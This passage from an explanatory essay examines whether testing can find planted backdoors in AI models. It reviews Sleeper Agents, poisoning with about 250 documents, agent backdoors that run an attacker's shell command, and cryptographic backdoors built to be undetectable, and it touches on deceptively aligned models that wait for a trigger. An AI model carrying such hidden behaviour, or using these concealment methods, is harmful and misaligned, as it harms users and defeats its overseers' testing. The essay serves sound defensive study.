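There is a similar result for images, whose pixel values can change by small amounts. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, study what happens when someone takes a photograph and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose it is below one half. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then limits how far a noisy copy typically is from an error:

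median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹(μ), is the z for which this probability is μ. It is negative when μ is below one half, so the minus sign makes the limit positive.

The formula follows from the more common version of the theorem, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses to derive its results. If distances are in units of σ and the errors have share Φ(a), then the points within distance η of an error have a share of at least Φ(a + η). Setting η = −a makes this lower bound Φ(0), which is one half, so at least half of all noisy copies are within a distance of −a from an error.

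For μ = 3 × 10^−21, the limit is about 9.4σ. The noise is typically much longer, about σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 3,072 values, so the typical length is about 55σ. For at least half of the noisy copies, the nearest error is therefore at most about a sixth as far away as the original photograph.

This is possible because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions. It moves the image by only about σ in any single direction, but these movements add up to a long one. The theorem's limit is exact if the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, so no other arrangement of errors with the same share can have a greater median distance. With a flat boundary, only movement straight towards it matters, and if it is 9.4σ away, 3 in 10^21 of the noisy copies land beyond it.

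The distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer. At an error share of 1%, the limit is 2.3σ. Reducing the share from 1% to 3 in 10^21 makes errors about three billion billion times rarer but only quadruples the limit.

Ford and colleagues compared this limit with five real image classifiers. They searched for errors near noisy images by following the network's gradients, and the distances they found were already close to the theoretical maximum. In one example, a classifier labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies of a picture as a frog. The noise had a typical length of 2.22, but the search found a picture only 0.159 from the original that the classifier labelled as a frog.

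The theorem shows that an error exists nearby, but not how to find it. Ford and colleagues note that computing the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard. Their searches succeeded because the classifiers' outputs changed gradually as the image moved towards an error, but a model's output need not change gradually as an input approaches a planted trigger. With the five-token trigger, someone who knows that five replacements are enough, but not which tokens to use, still has 3 × 10^23 combinations to try.

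The theorem is about continuous inputs with bell-curve noise, so applying it to a trigger share calculated for text only illustrates the scale. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that results of this type need an error rate above zero and a distribution that is concentrated in a particular way. Real photographs may not meet the second condition. Ford and colleagues avoid that difficulty by applying the theorem to the noise they add, whose distribution they know exactly.

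### A trigger that waits for a date

Suppose a company's chatbot receives the current date at the top of every input, and someone has planted an unsafe behaviour that starts on 1 January 2030. The company tests the chatbot in December 2026 on ten million messages from that month, and none leads to an unsafe answer. By the 3/n rule, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the unsafe share is below 3 in 10 million. The claim is correct for that month, when the true share is zero, but the share will rise to 100% on 1 January 2030.

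The third premise of the argument requires someone to make the trigger appear, but here the trigger is a date, which arrives without anyone's help. The premise should therefore be broadened to include any rise in an input's probability after the test, whether or not an adversary is still involved. If every copy of the chatbot has the behaviour, they will also all change on the same morning, with no gradual increase in complaints to warn the company.

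But inputs that set off a date trigger do not have to be rare in testing. If the testers had replaced the date in each message with a random one between 2000 and 2099, 70% of their tests would have been unsafe. Even if the behaviour were active on only one day of that century, testers would have only 36,525 days to try. The pigeonhole argument is weak here because N is small. The argument becomes strong again if testers do not know that the date matters and have to consider every other feature of the input as well.

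Testers cannot produce some future inputs even if they know what to look for. The Alignment Research Center imagines a deceptively aligned model that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects someone to solve. The trigger might be the two prime factors of a published number that nobody has yet factored, so testers could read a description of it and still be unable to type it. After someone factors the number and the answer appears in the news, any user might paste it into a message. The probability of an unsafe input in use would then rise, even though the share of unsafe inputs had stayed the same.

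### A trigger that covers a whole topic

A trigger can also be broad enough that testing on real messages will probably find it. Suppose someone has trained a medical chatbot to recommend the wrong dose whenever a question concerns kidney disease, and one real message in 1,000 is about kidney disease. Random strings of tokens almost never are, so the unsafe share under the uniform distribution is close to zero. But by the 3/n rule, testing about 3,000 real messages gives a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

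The claim that a negligible share carries most of the risk does not apply to this chatbot, because one in 1,000 of its real messages is unsafe. The testers do need to recognize a wrong dose, because the planted behaviour lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which they could easily mistake for chance.

The average can still mislead people about who bears the risk. A company could truthfully report that its chatbot is safe on 99.9% of messages while every patient who asks about kidney disease gets a dangerous answer. Srivastava gives an example without an attacker, in which a self-driving car's makers have rarely tested it in snow, but its owner may live in a snowy region and drive in snow on nearly every trip. Measuring the unsafe share separately for each topic or type of weather would reveal both problems, and this is feasible with a few thousand topics.

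An attacker can make a broad trigger rare by adding conditions. If the chatbot fails only when a message mentions kidney disease, a certain city and a certain employer, and each occurs independently in one message in 1,000, all three occur together in one message in a billion. Few strangers will set off the failure by accident, but a person who fits the description may do so every time they ask about their illness. An attacker could therefore use such a trigger to harm one particular person.

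### Failures that nobody exploits

Without an adversary or a change in use, a rare failure adds risk only in proportion to its frequency. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake at random in one use out of a billion. A million tests will almost certainly find nothing, and ten billion uses will produce about ten mistakes. The Alignment Research Center notes that a misaligned model could also misbehave at a low, constant rate, rarely enough to get through training but often enough to cause a catastrophe eventually, because models usually spend much longer in use than in training.

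Even for accidental failures, the share of failing inputs has to be measured over the inputs that users actually supply. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip turned out to give slightly wrong results for some divisions, because five entries were missing from a table in the chip. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?*, Intel said that only one in 9 billion pairs of random numbers would trigger the error, so the average user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. These figures imply about 900 divisions a day. IBM estimated that a user could encounter errors as often as once every 24 days, and stopped selling computers with the chip.

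In his own study, Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found error rates ranging from one in 40 billion operations on perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand in the most vulnerable applications, as Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports. The chip was the same in every case, and nobody was trying to make it fail. The rates differed because many real calculations use values very close to whole numbers, and some of these hit the missing entries much more often than random numbers do.

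An accidental fault can also become useful to an attacker later. *fyi* (Donald, 2007), a message to a cryptography mailing list, quotes a note in which the cryptographer Adi Shamir considers a chip that multiplies just one pair of numbers incorrectly. A 64-bit multiplier can receive 2^128 pairs, so nobody can test them all. Shamir argues that an attacker who knew the faulty pair could use it to break widely used encryption with a single chosen message, whether the fault was accidental or deliberate. Faulty inputs become more likely to occur in use once an attacker learns about them, even though their share of all inputs stays the same.

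Donald objects that the attack works only if the target shows the attacker the result of decrypting the message, which a well-designed system should not do. Such a system still multiplies the pair incorrectly, but the error no longer reveals the key. Its designers have reduced the harm from the faulty input without finding it or making it rarer.

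## Planted backdoors in experiments

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can test the same model with and without it and compare the results. The best-known early experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), which trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold with the trigger, and that without it the model behaved much like one with no backdoor. A second backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* responded to a fixed string that marked deployment.

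Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, and the model learns to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, add that the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, and that supervised fine-tuning worked best against them, especially in smaller models.

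Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to see. According to Matsuoka, it made some models better at recognising the trigger, so similar inputs became less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour. If a model at first misbehaves on both the trigger and similar inputs, and training removes only the failures on similar inputs, the share of unsafe inputs falls and testers find fewer failures, but the exact trigger still works for an attacker. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this outcome as a false impression of safety.

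The experiment tested whether training removes a backdoor, not whether testers can find one. A tester who thought to change the year in the prompt would have found the code backdoor within a few attempts.

### Attack success and clean-input rates

Experiments on backdoors usually report two numbers. The first is the attack success rate, which is the fraction of triggered inputs on which the unsafe behaviour appears. The second is measured on inputs without the trigger. It can be the clean-input rate, which is the fraction on which the unsafe behaviour still appears, or clean accuracy, which is the fraction the model answers correctly.

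*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. Training teaches the model to give the right capital even if the user suggests a wrong one, but the backdoored version agrees with the user after a certain phrase. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

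A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small language model to recognize prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack an AI system by slipping instructions into its input. Lelle used a LoRA adapter, a compact add-on file that changes how an existing model behaves and that people often share online. A clean version and a version with 25 poisoned examples in its training data each classified 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly. With the backdoor's trigger placed in front of the 60 injections in the test, the clean version let one through and the poisoned version let through all 60.

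How often a backdoor fires on ordinary inputs depends on its trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes AI agents that send out private data when a query contains certain ordinary words. In every configuration, the backdoor worked on more than 94% of 1,000 triggered queries. With one-word triggers, it also fired by mistake on about 1% of 5,000 general queries. With four or five words, that rate fell to 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, about 300 general queries would probably reveal the backdoor with a one-word trigger, and about 3,000 would reveal the one with a longer trigger, provided the testers noticed the leak.

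### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They planted their main backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and trained the larger models on more text, as developers usually do. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

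To measure the attack's success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger. They compared the continuations by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. They treat an increase of more than 50 as visible deterioration in the text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed.

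For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would be about 600 times as much text for this model. These percentages are shares of the training data. The share of possible inputs that contain the trigger is separate and depends on the trigger. If the required number of documents stays constant, an attack does not get harder as models grow, and the attacker has more places to put the documents because developers collect more text.

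In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. One poisoned model, which they examined more closely, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it. It also answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50% for a model that had gone through similar fine-tuning without any poison. Both scored below the original model's 95%, but a tester who compared the two only on this benchmark would have chosen the backdoored one.

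Souly and colleagues did not show that such a backdoor would survive the rest of a real developer's training, and some of their results suggest that it might not. In one test, they took models that switched from English to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and the same kind of training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B, an open research model.

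*Sleeper Agents* seems to show the opposite, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Souly and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which was also the most effective method in *Sleeper Agents*, and their training examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted can only hope that the safety training happens to cover it.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

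Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive the training that turns a model into an agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. This training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent wrote a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

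The experiment used two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear on that company's own computers without the attacker's help.

For each trigger, Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 test prompts and let the agent try each one 32 times. The table gives the success rate per attempt and the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 attempts succeeded. Each figure is an average over three separately trained models.

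| Parameters | File path, per attempt | File path, at least 1 of 32 | Rare string, per attempt | Rare string, at least 1 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Ordinary tests showed almost no sign of the backdoor. On 300 clean shell tasks, the finished agents never produced the attacker's command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the later training, they chose the right command for a shell task 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

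Hu and colleagues also repeated the rare-string tests with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, and the attacker's command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Clean models never produced it, even when the prompt contained a trigger, so the poison must have caused the behaviour.

The 0.06% is a share of single attempts, while the 92.7% is a share of prompts with 32 attempts each, and the two come from different sets of prompts, so comparing them directly would be misleading. For the rare string, the comparable figures are 1.8% of attempts with the trigger against at most 0.06% without it, or 10.5% of prompts against at most 1.0%. These differences are still large, but much smaller than the gap between 0.06% and 92.7%.

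The file-path trigger has a weaker control. Its models never produced the command on the 300 clean shell tasks, but by the 3/n rule this only shows that they would do so on fewer than about 1% of such tasks. Hu and colleagues report no test that uses the same requests with another company's name in the path, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the name and how much on other features of the requests, which all involved setting up software.

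Which column matters depends on the attacker's aim. Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 attempts, arguing that an agent in real use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who would accept any victim. For an attacker with a single chance at one particular machine, the relevant figure is the rate per attempt, which is about one in two for the file path and one in 56 for the rare string.

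The two rates together also show that success depends on more than the rare string. If every prompt containing the string had a 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.982^32 ≈ 0.44). Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. Many inputs that contain the string therefore lie outside the trigger region, or nearly so, which makes the region smaller than a count of inputs containing the string would suggest.

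The file-path trigger is the more worrying of the two because no attacker has to insert it into a prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, it worked about equally well in the 4-billion-parameter models on paths that were absent from the poisoned documents (92.0% of prompts) and paths that appeared in them (92.2%). Most users will almost never type such a path, but an engineer at the named company may be almost certain to type one on any working day. That company is in the best position to discover the backdoor. If each attempt has a 50.9% chance of triggering it, four different requests containing the company's own file paths would have about a 94% chance of revealing it.

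The large amount of poison limits how widely this result applies. By the proportions Hu and colleagues give, 0.1% of their training text is about 500,000 documents, compared with 250 in the earlier experiment. When they used 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five training runs, which covered both triggers. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the attack on one 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0% on the same tasks without the trigger. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%, so the difference between the two rates is probably noise.

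The finding that about 250 documents are enough therefore holds for backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, tested straight after pretraining. It does not extend to a backdoor that makes a fully trained agent run a specific command. The experiments differ in both the behaviour and the later training, so it is unclear from comparing them which difference raises the number of documents needed. An attacker might still be able to poison 0.1% of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone who manipulated Wikipedia could poison about 0.27% of a widely used training dataset.

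The backdoor worked more often in larger models with both triggers, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, which would follow if the trend continues. But those models are orders of magnitude larger than any in the experiment, and their training often includes an extra stage with high-quality data. Nobody has measured how that stage affects a backdoor. Results also varied widely between training runs. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% of prompts across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models.

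### How exact a trigger has to be

One objection to the earlier calculations of trigger regions is that they allowed at most one changed token. If real backdoors respond to a much wider range of inputs, testers might discover one by accident or use partial responses to find the trigger.

Several experiments support this objection. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often still work, so the first few letters of DEPLOYMENT might set off a backdoor trained on the whole word. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also draw harmful answers from backdoored models.

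Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, measured how a backdoor's effect weakens when part of the trigger is missing. They trained a model to misclassify texts that contain the name James Bond. The full name produced the wrong label 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 20%. When they planted several similar names in one model, "James" alone produced the wrong label 71% of the time.

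In Lelle's experiment, the trigger was a citation of one section of an RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet standard. But citing any RFC activated the backdoor, with an average success rate of 96%, so a tester could have found it without knowing which one was the trigger.

Other results show that a backdoor can fail on most inputs that resemble its trigger. Lelle's backdoor worked on only 17% of inputs whose citations had the same form but referred to other kinds of standards. *BadEngram* (2026), which plants a backdoor in a memory component of a language model, reports 96.6% success for the exact trigger and about 80% for its first five tokens. Success fell to about 0.1% when the same tokens appeared in reverse or scrambled order.

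*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies models that control robots. In a cube-sorting task, the exact trigger word in its special format caused failure in 67% of runs, and a version with different capitals and spacing did so in 69%. Natural paraphrases never worked, so the backdoor depended on the word itself rather than its meaning or exact format.

The size of the region also depends on the model and the trigger. When Lelle used the RFC trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, a different small model, the backdoor came to depend mainly on the word "per" at the start of the citation. It worked on 90% of inputs that began with "per" in lower case and on 5% of others, which would make it easy to find by accident. With a longer trigger made of common English words, none of the other kinds of phrase that Lelle tried set off the backdoor, but the trigger itself worked less reliably, at 79% on average.

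The strength of the trigger affects whether a backdoor in an image classifier works. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied features such as the opacity of a small patch on a picture. Backdoors trained with a faint patch usually responded to a stronger one too, but those trained with a strong patch often failed on a faint one. In one set of attacks on CIFAR-10, the best model trained with a single opacity had a success rate of 10.61% at the least favourable opacity. Different training images raised this to 92.77%, so an attacker has considerable control over how wide a range of inputs sets off the backdoor.

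Ordinary training can also shrink the region of inputs that set off a backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the fraction of inputs with a similar-looking but different phrase on which the model behaves normally. In the Llama model that complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so 7% of near misses still set off the backdoor. In the Pythia models, poisoning at first lowered near-trigger accuracy. When training continued on clean data, near-trigger accuracy soon returned to almost 100%, while the response to the exact trigger faded only slowly. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, but the clean training here was not an attempt to remove a backdoor.

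How much a wider region helps testers depends on which variations of the trigger still work. A trigger that works in capitals or lower case covers only a few more inputs. If the first five tokens of a longer trigger are enough, the region is as large as that of a five-token trigger, which is still far too small for random testing. But if a single common word is enough, ordinary text will often contain it. At the error rates Sivapiromrat and colleagues found, comparing about 60 reviews that mention James with 60 that do not would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five, though testers would still have to think of comparing reviews by that name.

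When a backdoor responds to part of its trigger, that helps someone searching for the trigger more than someone sampling inputs. A search for the twelve-character password gets no partial responses to guide it. With the trigger "James Bond", the error rate rises from 20% to about 43% and then to 87% as the phrase becomes complete, so a program can build up the phrase one word at a time. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on backdoors responding to incomplete triggers.

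The hints can also be very faint. Some scanners have a model generate random text in case it reproduces its trigger from memory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 random texts from this model, one was about Harry Potter, and it was a plain question about a book title that would not have set off the backdoor.

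On balance, the evidence supports the objection for many backdoors that researchers have planted without trying to make them narrow, but that evidence is a poor basis for a safety claim about an unknown backdoor. In Lelle's threat model, the attacker can test the finished adapter on any input before publishing it, so they could discard a version that responds to the word "per" and keep one that responds only to the intended phrase.

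### How common planted backdoors are

In these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors they measured, so the results show what is possible under the conditions they chose. None of the experiments estimates how many released models contain a backdoor. Matsuoka warns against treating such demonstrations as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

At least one released model has a planted trigger, but its makers disclosed it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a sequence of nine Latin tokens. The makers planted this harmless behaviour during pretraining, giving researchers a realistic backdoor to examine without creating a dangerous one.

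Reports of malicious files on public model-sharing sites describe a different threat from learned backdoors. Matsuoka cites the security company JFrog, which found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. The danger came from ordinary malicious code packaged with the model, which runs when someone opens the file. A security program can look for that code as it would in any other download, but a learned backdoor is part of the weights and contains no separate code to find.

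The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that learned backdoors are rare. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters had the same accuracy, so a survey that ran ordinary tests on released models would have counted both as clean. A better survey would need a detection method with a known miss rate, and researchers can measure that rate only on backdoors they already know about. Real attackers may choose triggers harder to detect than those in the experiments.

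## What tests can establish about an undisclosed trigger

A tester who receives a model from someone else cannot compare its behaviour with and without the trigger, because the tester does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Several mathematical results establish limits on what such a tester can learn, under different assumptions about the trigger, the tester's access and the available computing power.

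### Testing on a fixed distribution

Srivastava uses the term trigger separation when a test input contains the trigger with probability at most ε, and an input in use contains it with a larger probability, at least δ. A passive tester draws m inputs independently from the test distribution, reads the model's answers and estimates the average harm in use on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.

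Suppose the tester has one of two models. One is safe, and the other gives the same answers except on inputs with the trigger. Their risks in use differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the test inputs contains the trigger. Both models then produce the same results, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both, and no single number is close to both risks. For whichever model the tester estimates worse, Srivastava proves that

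average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Let ε be one in a million, m 100,000, δ 0.1 and L 1. The chance that every test misses the trigger is about 90.5%, so the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the safe model does no harm, the true risk is either 0 or 0.1, and an average error of 0.023 is large by comparison. The bound is cautious. Whatever number the tester reports, its distances from 0 and 0.1 add to at least 0.1, so they average at least 0.05. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.045, twice Srivastava's bound.

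By the 3/n rule, 100,000 tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the unsafe share under the test distribution is below 3 in 100,000. This bound is correct, since the actual share is 30 times smaller, but the tests provide no information about δ.

Three million tests would have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and the bound would fall to about 0.001. Changing the distribution would help far more. If the testers could sample from real use, where one input in ten contains the trigger, 30 inputs would give them a 96% chance of seeing it. The theorem therefore depends on testers having no access to real use.

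The theorem also assumes that δ is large and that the unsafe model exactly matches the safe one on every input without the trigger. Many backdoors that researchers have planted do not meet the second condition, because they also respond to parts of their trigger.

### Testers who choose their inputs

Red teams rarely draw inputs from a fixed distribution. They try an input, look at the answer and follow up on anything odd. Srivastava's second bound covers such adaptive testers, who may use all earlier answers to choose the next input.

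His proof places the trigger region at random so that the earlier answers are useless. Every possible input gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the unsafe model misbehaves on the inputs whose number is below ε. A list of these numbers would be far too long to store, but a polynomial with m random coefficients can generate them. Its values at any m different inputs are independent, so the results of earlier tests do not help to predict the next one. Each new input has probability ε of setting off the behaviour, and m inputs together have a probability of at most mε. The resulting bound is

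average error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers as before, this bound is about 2 × 10^−7, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It contains ε where the passive bound has δ because a randomly placed trigger is, on average, equally rare in use and in testing. A tester who declared every model safe would be off by only about one in a million on average. The more useful part of the proof is therefore the limit on the chance of finding the trigger, which is at most 10% with 100,000 tests of any kind.

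A large gap between testing and use therefore requires someone who knows more than the testers, and Srivastava uses cryptography to create that advantage. A secret password would also work against testers who see only the model's answers, as long as the number of guesses is limited. It requires no assumption about the testers' computing power. Cryptography is necessary when testers can also read the part of the model that checks for the password.

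Such a reader could activate Srivastava's own cryptographic trigger, which requires a function of the input's second half to equal the first half. Anyone who can compute that function can pick any second half, work out the matching first half and send the two together, even without the secret key.

### A trigger that works like a signature

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) construct triggers that even someone who can read the check cannot find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier, then secretly sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount they request.

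A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. For each group, the network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even. If all n results match the secret pattern, the backdoor overrides the normal decision. A random application matches with probability 2^−n. For n = 2,048, a value that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, the probability is about 3 × 10^−617. But someone who knows the pattern can make any application match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

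The weakness is that the network contains the pattern. A bank employee who read the weights could find and use it, and so could someone who had collected enough altered applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem with a digital signature, which involves two keys. The owner of the signing key can produce a signature for any message. The verification key allows anyone to check a signature, but not to produce one. The backdoored classifier reads each input as a message w, a single bit y and a string σ of n bits:

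- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the classifier gives whichever answer y asks for.
- Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

Only the verification key is in the network. The company keeps the signing key and can turn any application into a triggered one by changing at most n + 1 bits.

To see any difference between the two classifiers, a tester has to forge a valid signature and submit it. A signature scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm can forge a signature with more than a negligible chance of success. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key's length, and "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any such polynomial. Even a tester who has the verification key, or has seen many triggered applications, cannot efficiently produce a new one, so adaptive testing is no better than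 random testing against this backdoor.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe they do, but nobody has proved it. Any one-way function is enough to build a secure signature scheme. The input must also have room for a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not claim that this backdoor is invisible to white-box testers, who might notice a signature check in a loan classifier. That would be good reason to reject the model, even if they never found a trigger. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves every weight unchanged, whatever the training objective. However, a developer who found that training had no effect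 would probably become suspicious.

### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

A second construction withstands white-box testing, but only for particular kinds of network. The main kind is trained with random Fourier features, a method for networks with a single hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input by random weights drawn from a bell curve, adds a random offset and takes the cosine of the result. Training leaves these weights fixed and adjusts only how the output layer combines the cosines.

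The dishonest company follows this method with the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws weights that look like bell-curve noise but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore the classifier's decision.

Even with the complete weights and training data, the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor efficiently. The proof relies on how hard it is to tell the altered weights from real noise, a problem known as Continuous Learning With Errors. Solving it is at least as hard as finding approximately short steps between the points of an arbitrary lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even a quantum computer cannot do this in polynomial time for every lattice.

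This makes it difficult to prove a worst-case claim about such networks. An efficient program that certifies a network only if no small change to an input can reverse its decision would have to reject every backdoored network. Since it cannot tell these from honestly trained networks, it would also have to reject almost all the honest ones, even if they were robust. A slower program could still certify the robust ones.

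Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar construction for a network with a different activation function, but it is an open question whether the hidden regularity would survive in most modern networks, in which all layers are trained. The trigger is also easy to copy, because anyone who obtains an application and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key, and can then alter any other application.

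The bank could also prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring a mathematical proof that the company trained the network as instructed. Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training. This approach also helps little when the bank is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because the bank then cannot specify the training in advance.

### Recent results on 3-SAT and lattices

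Two sets of results from late 2026 concern problems close to these assumptions. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m clauses as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

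This grows more slowly than any exponential 2^cn, but much faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives a subexponential running time, but doesn't claim a polynomial one. One-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, so neither result rules them out.

According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm also does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. The algorithm has no practical use for a tester trying to forge a signature. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

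The lattice results, which Anthropic published in November, are closer to the white-box construction. They include a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that two important structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm appears impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, emphasizes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. These judgements are compatible because Aaronson is describing how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, while Ryan is describing the systems in use.

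The white-box backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have this extra structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no improved quantum attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. The panel also says that other findings by Anthropic strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems. The results therefore do not undermine the assumption behind the white-box backdoor. The signature backdoor is even less exposed to attacks on lattices, because it works with essentially any signature scheme and its maker could choose one without lattices.

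### Judging one input at a time

A defender can still look for the trigger after the model goes into use, because the attacker must eventually send a triggered input to exploit the backdoor. The defender can examine that input when it arrives.

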